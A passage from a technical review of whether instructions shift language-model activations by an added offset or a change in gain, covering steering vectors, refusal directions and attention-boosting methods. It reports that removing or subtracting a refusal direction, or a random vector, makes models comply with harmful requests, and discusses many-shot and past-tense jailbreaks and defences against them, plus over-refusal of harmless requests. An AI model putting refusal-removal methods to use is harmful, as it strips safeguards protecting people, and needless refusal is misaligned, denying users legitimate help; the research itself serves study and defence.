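Small additions are therefore close to pure offsets, and the rescaling becomes important only once the added vector is comparable in length to h. If the added vector points partly against h, it can shorten the residual vector, and normalization then scales features up instead of down. For example, when the added vector is half as long as h and at 120 degrees to it, features perpendicular to the addition become about 15% larger after normalization.

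The same addition can therefore have different effects in different places. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that the length of residual vectors grows with depth and varies a good deal. Adding a steering vector of length 20 would multiply a residual vector of length 20 by 0.71, but one of length 100 by 0.98.

RMSNorm rescales only the copy of the residual stream that a block reads, and the block's output goes back into the unscaled stream. A perpendicular feature therefore has the same size in the residual stream before and after the addition, but its size just after RMSNorm is multiplied by 0.71.

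Scaling all the old features by the same factor preserves their proportions to each other, but it still changes the result wherever something else in the calculation stays the same size. In attention, for example, if a feature of the current token contributes 2 to an earlier token's score, it multiplies that token's unnormalized weight by e², or 7.4. Scaled by 0.71, the feature contributes 1.41 and multiplies the weight by only 4.1. The two kinds of division can therefore compound in a model that doesn't normalize its queries again.

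Some experimental evidence suggests that a normalization layer can weaken the effect of an offset. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B at mathematics. The model's average score across six benchmarks was 20.9 and 21.1 with vectors at layers 23 and 24, but 35.5 and 38.2 with vectors at the neighbouring layers 22 and 25. To find the cause, they trained more vectors at points between layers 24 and 25. Placing the vector just after layer 25's input normalization, instead of before it, largely closed the gap.

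This shows where the obstacle is, but not whether it comes from the division or from the learned scales, which could also suppress particular directions. The gap was also smaller when the model always chose its most probable next token. Layers 23 and 24 then scored 31.4 and 33.4, compared with 37.1 and 40.8 for their neighbours. Steering worked well at most other layers, whose vectors also had to pass through normalization, so the obstacle looks more like a peculiarity of one place in one model than a general limit on steering.

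### Context rewritten as a change of weights

A separate line of work describes the effect of a prompt without mentioning attention shares. Let a be a token's vector after attention when the context is absent, and a + δ the vector when it is present. The feed-forward part begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. Dherin and colleagues proved that we can delete the context and get the same result by adding to W the matrix

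ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/|a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = |a|², so (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). ΔW has rank 1, so its output is always a multiple of Wδ, and that output is zero for any input perpendicular to a. Many other changes to W would give the same result for a, but ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries.

In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries δ around the feed-forward part, so the matrix alone is not enough. Dherin and colleagues therefore add δ to the bias at the end of the block, which they note is similar to adding a steering vector. Applying both changes layer by layer reproduced the intermediate outputs of a ten-layer transformer, trained on simple regression problems, to within about one part in a million.

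Most current models lack that bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to the designs of Gemma, Llama, Falcon and others. In a Gemma block, rank-1 changes to two matrices correct what the feed-forward part reads, and a change to the learned scale of an RMSNorm step corrects the rest. That scale multiplies each entry of the feed-forward part's output, f, before the result joins the residual stream. Increasing the scale by δ/f, entry by entry, adds δ to the result, so the offset comes entirely from a change in gain.

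The trick requires every entry of f to be nonzero and is numerically fragile when an entry is tiny. The researchers tested it on Gemma 3 1B with a request for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. In 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with it. In a less precise 16-bit format, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the method raised this to 100%. The proof fails for a block that ends in RMSNorm with no learned scale, because the block's output has a fixed length and cannot absorb an arbitrary δ. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

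They also make clear that this reveals little about how the model works. Infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and the fact that one exists doesn't mean the model computes any of them. The changes also depend on the token, so they have to be recalculated for each new token of the reply.

### Why the choice of description still matters

Any offset can be rewritten as a gain only if the gain may differ for every token, so it still makes sense to ask which one a prompt applies. We can see the difference by comparing two possible instructions on the earlier pair of requests, which have refusal values of 8 and 1.

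| | Change in value | As an offset | As a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either instruction, harmful request | 8 → 4 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Instruction A, harmless request | 1 → −3 | −4 | −3 |
| Instruction B, harmless request | 1 → 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

An offset or a gain can describe any single row exactly. Across the two requests, instruction A fits one offset but would need two different gains, while instruction B fits one gain but would need two different offsets. Only the description that stays constant lets us predict the effect on a third request. We can therefore say whether an instruction adds or rescales once we specify which quantity we are measuring and which inputs one rule must cover.

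In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a rule. They replaced the token-by-token changes with one vector and one matrix per layer, used for all inputs. The vector that minimizes squared error is the average of the individual δ's, the familiar difference of means. The matrix gives the best linear prediction of Wδ from a, so its effect depends on the input.

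On Gemma 3 1B, these fixed changes did as well as the written instruction at adding and multiplying numbers (100% in both cases) and at rewriting toxic sentences. They reached 92.7% on translating French words, against 97.4% with the instruction, but only 47.6% on naming a country's capital, against 79.0%. Fixed changes can apparently reproduce most of the effect of some instructions but much less of the effect of others.

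These results don't show how much the vector and the matrix each contributed. Comparing their contributions also wouldn't settle whether the instruction applies an offset. If typical activations lie far from zero, as Marshall and colleagues argued, they share a large component, which a matrix can turn into nearly the same output for every input. The matrix's effect could then be mostly constant, even though it looks input-dependent.

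Fitting a line is also difficult because attention can give each request a different gain, 1 − λ. Suppose the harmful request in our earlier example attracts a weight of 16 instead of 6, while the harmless one still attracts 6. The head's outputs are then 8.5 and 1. New text with a weight of 10 and a value of 0 reduces them to 5.67 and 0.5, a gain of 0.67 for the harmful request and 0.5 for the harmless one. A line through the two points has a slope of 0.69 and an intercept of −0.19. The slope matches neither gain, and the intercept could be mistaken for a small offset, although the new text added none. Recording each request's attention share along with the feature's value would reveal the error.

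## The case that instructions act as additive offsets

On the offset view, an instruction adds roughly the same vector to a model's activations whatever the user asks for. This fits the transformer architecture, in which every layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the view is right, the model should still behave as instructed when researchers delete the instruction and add its measured vector to the activations themselves.

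### Replacing an instruction with a vector

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, tried this on four models. To build a vector for "answer in JSON", they wrote requests, such as one for facts about Lionel Messi, with and without the instruction. They then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token and divided it by its length to get a direction, u.

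The directions matched their instructions. When the researchers converted each direction into scores for output tokens, the JSON direction gave high scores to opening braces and the word "JSON", and the German one gave high scores to German words such as "die" and "im".

With no instruction, the models met the format requirements about 10% of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence without commas. Steering with the vectors raised this to about 30%, and the written instructions raised it to between 60% and 90%, depending on the model. The vectors therefore added about 20 percentage points, compared with 50 to 80 for the written instructions. Using both together worked better than the written instruction alone in two of the four models.

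This is good evidence that a vector can carry part of an instruction, but the format experiments did not use a pure offset. Stolfo and colleagues chose a new strength for each activation x:

c = z̄ − u·x

Here z̄ is the average value of u·x on requests that include the instruction. Adding c·u changes the feature's value to u·x + c, which always equals z̄. In the notation a' = g·a + b, the gain is 0 and the offset is z̄. If z̄ is 6, a request that starts at 1 goes up by 5 and one that starts at 8 goes down by 2. Only the experiments on reply length used fixed strengths.

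They also compared the activations directly. In the model Phi-3, two unrelated requests had more similar activations when both asked for quotation marks around the answer than when neither did. When two unrelated requests both asked for an answer in Urdu, their activations were more similar than those of a single request with and without that instruction. Adding the same vector to both requests would have this effect, but so would a gain below 1 on whatever distinguishes them.

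*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes many steering methods as prone to oversteering, in which the text gets worse as the vector increases the emphasis on the instruction. It attributes this to settings that stay fixed throughout a reply, which fits the earlier finding that the size of a prompt's effect varies from token to token.

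### Adding and removing refusal

Format is a fairly superficial property of a reply. Refusal is closer to what system prompts and jailbreaks change, and Arditi and colleagues studied it with the same kind of subtraction. They compared 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones at every layer and at each token that the chat format places after a request. Each comparison gave a candidate vector, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

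When they added this vector at one layer, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. An offset is therefore enough to produce a refusal. But the researchers suppressed refusals with a gain of zero, by removing the direction, so the two results together don't favour either view of instructions. (They also found that one kind of jailbreak text lowers the signal along this direction.)

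An offset can also suppress refusals. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) subtracted a refusal vector instead of removing the refusal direction, and three models then complied with most harmful requests.

Arditi and colleagues also found that, with the refusal direction removed everywhere, Llama 2 models complied with far fewer harmful requests when their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, was present. This counts against the simplest offset view, because if the prompt worked only by adding to the refusal direction, removing that direction would cancel its effect. The prompt must also affect refusal in some other way, though this could be an offset along a different direction. Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, behaved similarly with and without it.

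Refusal does seem to have several directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed one for each of 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including refusals of hate speech and responses to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same result. As the strength increased, the model refused more harmful requests and more benign ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

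Geometry may explain part of this. A vector of length 8 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to some axis moves the feature on that axis by 4, just like a vector of length 4 that points along it. An experimenter who increases the strength until steering works can therefore succeed with a direction quite different from the one the model uses. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with refusal vectors made by three methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 to one another, but they worked through largely the same connections inside the model.

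A single direction works least well for needless refusals of harmless requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that one direction is enough for refusals of harmful requests, but that the directions behind needless refusals vary by task. So an instruction to stop refusing harmless requests would probably be hard to replace with one fixed vector.

### Setting refusal to a chosen level

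Steering by addition takes no account of how strongly the model already represents refusal. Marshall and colleagues therefore proposed affine concept editing, which combines removal and addition. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant.) It replaces a feature's value with

a' = μ₀ + t(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₀ is the average value on harmless requests, μ₁ is the average on harmful ones, and t is the setting that the experimenter controls. With t = 0 the model should comply with everything, and with t = 1 it should refuse everything. The table applies each method to the earlier pair of requests, taking their values as the two averages.

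| Method | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 1 |
| Add 7 | 15 | 8 |
| Subtract 7 | 1 | −6 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Affine edit, t = 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Affine edit, t = 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding 7 gives the harmless request a normal level of refusal but pushes the harmful one far above any normal level. Subtracting 7 pushes the harmless request far below any normal level. The affine edit keeps both requests at levels the model normally produces, which may be why it avoided the gibberish that removal alone caused in one recurrent model.

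Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models. Setting t controlled refusal more reliably than addition did, although no method gave full control over some models. On Llama 3 8B, control was nearly complete only when they overshot by setting t to −0.5 or 1.5. They suggest that the measured direction may be slightly wrong or that the edit may leave behind some information about refusal.

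These results support part of the offset view. A model's position along an axis strongly affects whether it refuses, and the harmless average is a better baseline than zero. But the affine edit discards the feature's existing value, as the format experiments did, so we can't tell from it whether a written instruction would add to that value or scale it.

### A prior plus evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) make a more developed argument for additivity, starting from behaviour, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked each model whether it would say a given statement, to be answered "Yes" or "No". One answer matched a persona the model would normally avoid, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The prompt also contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona, and the researchers added a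 steering vector for the persona at one layer.

They describe the model's answer as the result of Bayesian inference about which persona applies. If the persona's probability is p, its odds are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds (those before any evidence) by a factor for the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. With slightly different letters from theirs, the log-odds of a persona-matching answer are

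L = L₀ + r·N^q + k·m

L₀ is the prior term, which is low for a persona the model avoids. N is the number of examples, and m is the steering strength. The researchers fit L₀, r, q and k to the data.

Earlier studies found that additional examples have diminishing returns that follow a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth example contributes an amount of evidence proportional to n^(q−1), with q between 0 and 1, instead of counting every example equally. The sum of N such contributions is approximately N^q/q, and the constant factor 1/q is included in r. The evidence term therefore grows as N^q instead of in proportion to N. With q = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

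The steering term follows from assuming that the log-odds are a linear function of the residual vector h, w·h plus a constant. Adding m·v to h then changes the log-odds by m(w·v). This doesn't depend on h, so steering shifts the log-odds equally on every input, as a change in the prior would.

The table shows how the terms combine if L₀ = −6, r = 1, q = 0.5 and k = 2.

| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, m = 1 | Probability |
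|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

Steering always adds 2 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points in the first row, 38 in the second and 10 in the third. With steering, the probability reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36. This would explain why many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, can seem to do little and then suddenly succeed.

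As with attention scores, whether an effect is additive or multiplicative depends on the scale. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 7.4 in every row.

For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers to 725 combinations of steering strength and number of examples, then predicted results at strengths they had left out. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and at 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. This is an impressive fit for so few numbers, although any two S-shaped curves in roughly the same place would correlate strongly. A more demanding test was to predict how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not, where the correlation was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Qwen.

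The formula holds only over a limited range. At high steering strengths, answers drifted towards 50%, even after many examples. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The experiments varied the number of examples but not the wording of an instruction. A system prompt would presumably count as evidence in the formula, but the results don't show how much evidence one sentence of instruction supplies or whether that amount is the same for every request.

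### Inputs that move the wrong way

Each of the 725 data points was an average over 100 random sequences of examples, but the theory also implies that steering shifts the log-odds of every individual input by the same amount. Earlier measurements by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, contradict this for Llama 2 7B. The researchers compared the model's scores for the two possible answers with and without steering, using 36 sets of questions from the same collection. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of inputs, with the proportion ranging from 3% to 50% across the question sets.

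If steering changes the log-odds for three inputs by 3, 2 and −1, the average change is 1.33. A formula could predict that average perfectly and still get the direction wrong for the third input.

This seems to happen because different questions require different vectors. A steering vector here is the activation on the intended answer minus the activation on the other answer, averaged over many questions. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when activations for the two answers overlapped less along the steering vector.

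*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis (Braun, 2025), separates the directions of these differences from their lengths. It covers largely the same experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation. The lengths varied by similar proportions in reliable and unreliable sets. An individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most reliable sets and more than four times as long in the least reliable. An average of vectors is short when they partly cancel. If all the differences have the same length, a ratio of 2 means that their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 means 0.25, or about 76 degrees.

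Another result in the thesis favours the offset view. Braun made some vectors by placing instructions for or against the behaviour before the questions and recording activations before the model answered. The differences between the two conditions were much more consistent across questions than those used for the other vectors. On most question sets, a vector from only ten questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from all of them. If the questions deviate from the average independently, the difference for a typical single question would have a similarity of about 0.7 or more. The instructions therefore moved activations in a fairly consistent direction. But these vectors steered no more reliably than the others, so a consistent direction in the activations doesn't guarantee a consistent effect on answers.

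### From log-odds back to activations

If an instruction shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every request, and the log-odds are w·h plus a constant, then w·h must also change by the same amount on every request. This constrains the residual vector h along only one of its thousands of dimensions, the direction of w. The instruction could also halve every feature perpendicular to w without affecting the log-odds. The constant shift could even come from a multiplicative change earlier in the network, as in the previous example of an attention head whose output fell to zero.

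The reverse inference also fails, because later layers can turn a constant offset into a different change for each input. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes successful steering to an approximately linear readout, which lets an added vector contribute separately to the output. In its experiments, steering concepts that were present in the residual stream but not aligned with the output had no effect until late layers, such as layer 22 in Gemma.

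Even with a perfectly linear readout, a token's probability can rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, so a dose-response curve that turns downwards is not evidence against an offset. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified language model and tests its predictions on eleven language models. Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and −2, and each unit of steering adds 0, 1 and 2 to them. The second token's probability is 12% without steering, 45% at a strength of 2.5 and 12% again at a strength of 5, because the third token has overtaken it.

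### Two changes to the same prompt

Some evidence of additivity also comes from the log-probabilities of text alone. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, gave 552 models the same prompts and measured the log-probability of a fixed response to each. They repeated the measurements after adding "Let's think step by step" to each prompt, after writing the prompt twice, and after doing both. The changes in log-probability from the two separate edits approximately added up to the change from making both. Across models, the correlation between the sum and the combined change, each averaged over responses, was 0.987.

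That correlation would be 1 even if the combined change were always 80% of the sum. The researchers also report a median error of 0.062, which is a more direct measure. But they divide the error by a length that reflects both the size of the shift and how much the model differs from the average model. The error could therefore be more than 6.2% of the shift.

Two changes can add up without either being an offset. Each edit could change the log-probability of every response by a different amount, and those amounts could still sum. Multiplicative changes also nearly add up when they are small. Two gains of 0.9 reduce a value of 10 to 8.1, and adding their separate effects predicts 8. Two gains of 0.5 reduce it to 2.5, but adding their effects predicts 0. Oyama and colleagues note that additivity follows wherever a linear approximation holds. A better test of the offset view would combine two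 instructions that each have a large effect on refusal.

### Why steering may work differently from text

A steering vector could work on every input and still tell us little about written instructions, because the two reach the reply by different routes. Experimenters often add the steering vector s to every token. An attention head then computes

Σ_j A_ij · W_V(x_j + s) = Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j + W_V · s

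The attention weights sum to 1, so they drop out of the last term. The head copies the vector in full no matter how it divides its attention. RMSNorm complicates this by rescaling both terms, but the vector still doesn't compete with other text for attention.

An instruction's effect depends on the share of attention its tokens receive. In the earlier example, a head gave the system prompt 0.2 of its attention. Adding 2 to the refusal value of every token would raise the head's output by 2. Adding 2 only at the system prompt's tokens would raise it by 0.4, or by 0.2 once new text had halved the system prompt's share.

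Cheng and colleagues tested how much steering relies on changes in attention. At each step of a reply, they ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights, then ran it again with steering but forced it to use the saved weights. They compared this with other interventions in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

| Intervention during steering | Average loss of steering's effect |
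|---|---|
| Freeze the attention weights | 8.83% |
| Freeze the value vectors that heads copy | 64% |
| Remove the steering vector's direct contribution to what heads copy | 47% |
| Remove its direct contribution to what feed-forward parts read | 45% |

Freezing the attention weights reduced steering's effectiveness by between 3% and 15%, depending on the model and the type of request. Steering for refusal therefore works mainly by changing what attention heads copy and what feed-forward layers receive as input, with little change in which tokens the heads attend to. The study covered only refusal, so steering for other behaviours might depend more on changes in the attention weights.

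This result partly supports the offset view. It confirms that an added vector can pass through attention as an offset, as the equation predicts. But text can influence a reply only through attention weights, and steering largely avoids that step. To test whether a real system prompt acts like a constant vector, researchers have to measure activations with the prompt in place.

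## The case that instructions act by changing gain

On the gain view, an instruction turns signals the model already computes up or down. Training has taught the model to recognise requests about weapons and to write refusals, so a system prompt that forbids discussing weapons only has to amplify those signals. The prompt should strongly affect the response to a request about weapons and barely affect the response to a request for a cake recipe, because the recipe request produces little weapons signal to multiply. A pure offset would push the model towards refusal by the same amount on both requests.

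### Turning up attention to an instruction

An instruction affects the reply only through attention. If the share of attention it receives limits its effect, raising that share should make the model follow it more closely. Three methods raise it while the model runs, without changing the model's parameters. Each adds a constant to some tokens' attention scores, which multiplies their unnormalized attention weights by a constant factor. In the formulas below, s is the instruction's share of attention in one head before the change.

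PASTA, a method from 2024, turns down everything else. In heads that its users pick by testing beforehand, it multiplies the weight of all text outside the instruction by a small number α. The instruction's share becomes

s / (s + α(1 − s))

SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) introduced in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, works in every head and aims for a target share ψ. Wherever s is below the target, it multiplies the instruction's weights by ψ/s, and the share becomes

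ψ / (1 + ψ − s)

This falls slightly short of ψ because the larger weights also raise the total that the softmax divides by.

InstABoost multiplies the instruction's weights by the same number M in every head and layer, which gives

M·s / (M·s + 1 − s)

It comes from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025). The table applies the three formulas to heads that start with different shares.

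| Starting share | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| SpotLight, ψ = 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| InstABoost, M = 5 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

SpotLight brings the share of attention on the instruction to nearly the same level in every head, including heads that had given it almost no attention and may have been doing something else useful. InstABoost barely changes those heads, so it doesn't require a search for the right heads.

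Raising attention to instructions improves how well models follow them. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight with a target of 0.1 on seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a benchmark of easily checked instructions such as minimum word counts, SpotLight increased how often each model followed every instruction in a prompt, by about 18% on average. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by 18.2% from start to finish without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. We would expect this if attention to the instructions falls as a conversation gets longer.

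Another test used system prompts that listed harmful topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to requests about them. SpotLight raised the rate of this exact reply to harmful requests by 9.7% on average, and the models also answered slightly more of the harmless requests. With PASTA, by contrast, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request in the test.

### The theory behind boosting

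Guardieiro and colleagues explain these effects with a simplified model in which all text consists of if–then rules. At each step, the model holds a set of facts, attends equally to every rule whose condition those facts meet, and adds up the rules' conclusions. If m instruction rules and k other rules apply, boosting the instructions by a factor of M gives each instruction rule a weight of M/(mM + k) and each other rule a weight of 1/(mM + k).

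A hostile rule in the user's text could erase a fact or insert one that nothing supports. For either attack to succeed, the rule's strength must exceed a level proportional to mM + k. Boosting therefore raises the required strength by a factor of

(mM + k) / (m + k)

With two instruction rules, eight other rules and M = 5, this is 18/10, or 1.8. With five of each and the same M, it is 3. So the protection is greater when the instruction supplies a larger share of the rules that apply.

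The same division weakens harmless rules. The weight of a detail in the user's question falls from 1/10 to 1/18. If M is too large, the model may lose track of the question. Guardieiro and colleagues checked both predictions on a model trained to solve synthetic logic problems. With stronger boosting, an attacker had to repeat the hostile text more times. Accuracy on problems without hostile text fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

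In this theory, the instruction still adds its conclusions to the model's state, and boosting attention to the instruction sets the size of that addition. The theory therefore explains why attention controls how strongly an instruction acts, but it doesn't show that an instruction multiplies the signals from a request.

### Boosted attention against added vectors

Guardieiro and colleagues also compared attention boosting with steering vectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks of each type. For steering vectors, it shows the best of the six kinds.

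| Type of task | Written instruction | Best vector | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 86.0 | 58.5 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 52.7 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Jailbreak | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Question answering | 62.5 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Toxicity | 64.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

InstABoost is the most consistent method here, but it outperforms every other method only on persona tasks. On question answering and toxicity, boosting did not improve on the written instruction alone. In the jailbreak row, the vector that reached 82.5% pointed in a random direction. Disturbing the activations was apparently enough to stop the model from refusing, so this result provides little evidence about whether refusal depends on an offset or a gain.

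The comparison between adding and scaling is also uneven. The boosted models received the written instruction, whereas the vectors seem to have replaced it. The researchers added vectors only in layers 13 to 18 but boosted attention in all layers.

The side effects differed in a way that fits the gain theory. Stronger vectors made the text repetitive and then incoherent. SpotLight kept the text readable but made the model stray from the question. When told to sound sad and asked to define art, the model gave a sad definition at a target of 0.2, but at 0.4 it only described its sadness. With InstABoost, the model still gave a definition at M = 19.

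### What boosting does to the request

The attention head from the earlier examples shows how boosting the system prompt affects the request's signal. The head gives unnormalized weights of 6 to the user's request, 2 to the system prompt and 2 to the rest of the text. On the refusal axis, a harmful request has a value of 10, a harmless one 0 and the system prompt 5. Boosting the system prompt's weight by a factor of 5 raises it to 10 and the total to 18.

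| | Harmful request | Harmless request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before boosting | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| After boosting | 6.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

These values satisfy a' = 0.56a + 2.2. Boosting multiplies the request's contribution by 0.56 and adds a constant, because the system prompt has the same value whatever the user asks. The head's outputs for the two requests therefore differ less than before, so boosting has weakened the signal of harm.

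Attention boosting should also work if the offset view is right, because if a system prompt adds a fixed amount along the refusal axis, more attention to the prompt makes that amount larger. The experiments show that attention share multiplies an instruction's influence, and that models often give instructions too little attention. They don't show what the instruction does to the request once the model attends to it.

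SpotLight's refusal results are harder to explain with a single fixed offset, because the model gave more exact refusals to harmful requests without answering fewer harmless ones. But the system prompt in that test named the harmful topics and told the model to answer everything else. Later layers could compare those topics with the request and add a refusal signal only when they matched. An offset that depends on the request in this way could look like a change in gain.

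### Scaling parts of the model

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, compared adding and multiplying more directly. They used language models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. At each chosen layer and token position, one method multiplied the activation vector by a learned number, and the other added a learned vector:

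h' = (1 + βα)h  or  h' = h + βv

In one task, the prompt contained the claim that the capital of Germany was Paris, followed by a question about what the capital was. The intervention should make the model prefer Berlin when β = 1 and Paris when β = −1. The training also penalized changes to the probabilities of unrelated words and rewarded interventions with few nonzero numbers.

On GPT-2 Small, multipliers and vectors offered similar trade-offs between flipping the answer and leaving other words alone. Each method supplied about half of the settings that no other setting beat on both counts. Multipliers supplied about 85% of the best trade-offs between flipping the answer and sparsity, but the sparsity measure favours them because it counts individual numbers. In the larger GPT-2 XL, changing one location takes one multiplier or a vector of 1,600 numbers.

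Vectors were clearly better in a separate test that used the same training settings for every method. The scores below measure how far the intervention fell short of making the intended answer rank first, so 0 is perfect.

| | Training prompts | New prompts | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multipliers | 0.99 | 1.57 | 2.66 |
| Added vectors | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.16 |
| Multipliers that depend on the activation | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.10 |

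Multipliers performed as well as offsets only when Stoehr and colleagues let them vary with the direction of the activation. Such a multiplier can be large for one request and near 1 for another, so it is no longer a single gain. These results show that scaling existing activations can be enough to change an answer, but they give no reason to prefer gain to offset as a general account of how instructions act.

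Scaling one component also differs from scaling the whole residual vector. Suppose two components add (3, 0) and (0, 4), for a total of (3, 4). Doubling both gives (6, 8), which points the same way, and RMSNorm removes the difference in length before the next block, although later additions change the direction of the longer vector less. Doubling only the first gives (6, 4), which points in a new direction. A multiplier on one component therefore works largely by changing the mix of signals.

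### Scaling heads as a defence

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) provides a more practical test of scaling. Some models refuse a harmful request phrased in the present tense but answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense, as if it were a question about history. Park and colleagues looked for attention heads that were involved when this attack succeeded but not when it failed. Setting those heads' outputs to zero lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points in four models.

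They then trained a gentler change that gives each entry of a chosen head's output its own multiplier. Training adjusts only these multipliers to make the model refuse the harmful requests. The full ASGuard method also fine-tunes the model's weights on refusals while the multipliers are in place, then removes the multipliers.

| | Attack success: original | Scaling only | Full method | Harmless requests refused: original | Scaling only | Full method |
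|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 13% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 37% | 8% | 12.9% | 42.6% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 26% | 19% | 70.5% | 72.4% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 17% | 9% | 43.5% | 48.8% | 69.2% |

The relevant columns here are those for scaling alone, because the finished model contains no multipliers. Rescaling a handful of heads can block many attacks, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests in all four models and more than doubled them in Llama. (These refusal rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the benchmark's harmless requests look suspicious.) Scaling alone also lowered Gemma's score on a general knowledge test from 72.2 to 50.3.

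For Llama and Qwen, this looks more like a general push towards refusal than a stronger response to harm. Multipliers can produce such a push because, as in the earlier example, turning down a head that writes about the same amount on every request shifts every request by about the same amount along the refusal axis.

### Keeping what a unit responds to

When attention multiplies a visual neuron's response by 1.3, the neuron still responds most strongly to the same stripes. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that language models should learn new subjects by scaling too, because this reuses existing features instead of disturbing them.

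GAIN freezes the model's weight matrices and learns one multiplier for each entry of the vector that enters an attention layer's output matrix. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, does the same in the feed-forward part. If W is the matrix and S is a diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the new matrix is W·S. LoRA, the usual lightweight alternative, adds the product of two narrow matrices, giving W + BA.

Multiplying W by S only rescales the columns of W, so W could produce any output of W·S from some input. LoRA can produce outputs that W could not, and Yao and colleagues argue that this is why models fine-tuned with LoRA forget what they learned earlier.

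They trained models on eight kinds of text in turn, then measured perplexity on the earlier ones. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Across five models of up to 70 billion parameters, GAIN-FFN lowered perplexity on the earlier text by 6.6% to 12.9%, while LoRA raised it by 17.9% to 36.1%. GAIN-FFN learned somewhat less from each new kind of text. In GPT-2 Large, it lowered perplexity on the most recent training text by 17.9%, compared with 21.4% for LoRA.

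The difference is large, but methods that add to the weights don't always cause forgetting. With a few old examples mixed into its training, LoRA improved performance on earlier text by 13.7%, about as much as GAIN-FFN. With 19 kinds of text, ordinary LoRA improved performance on the earlier ones by 2.0%, compared with 14.7% for GAIN-FFN.

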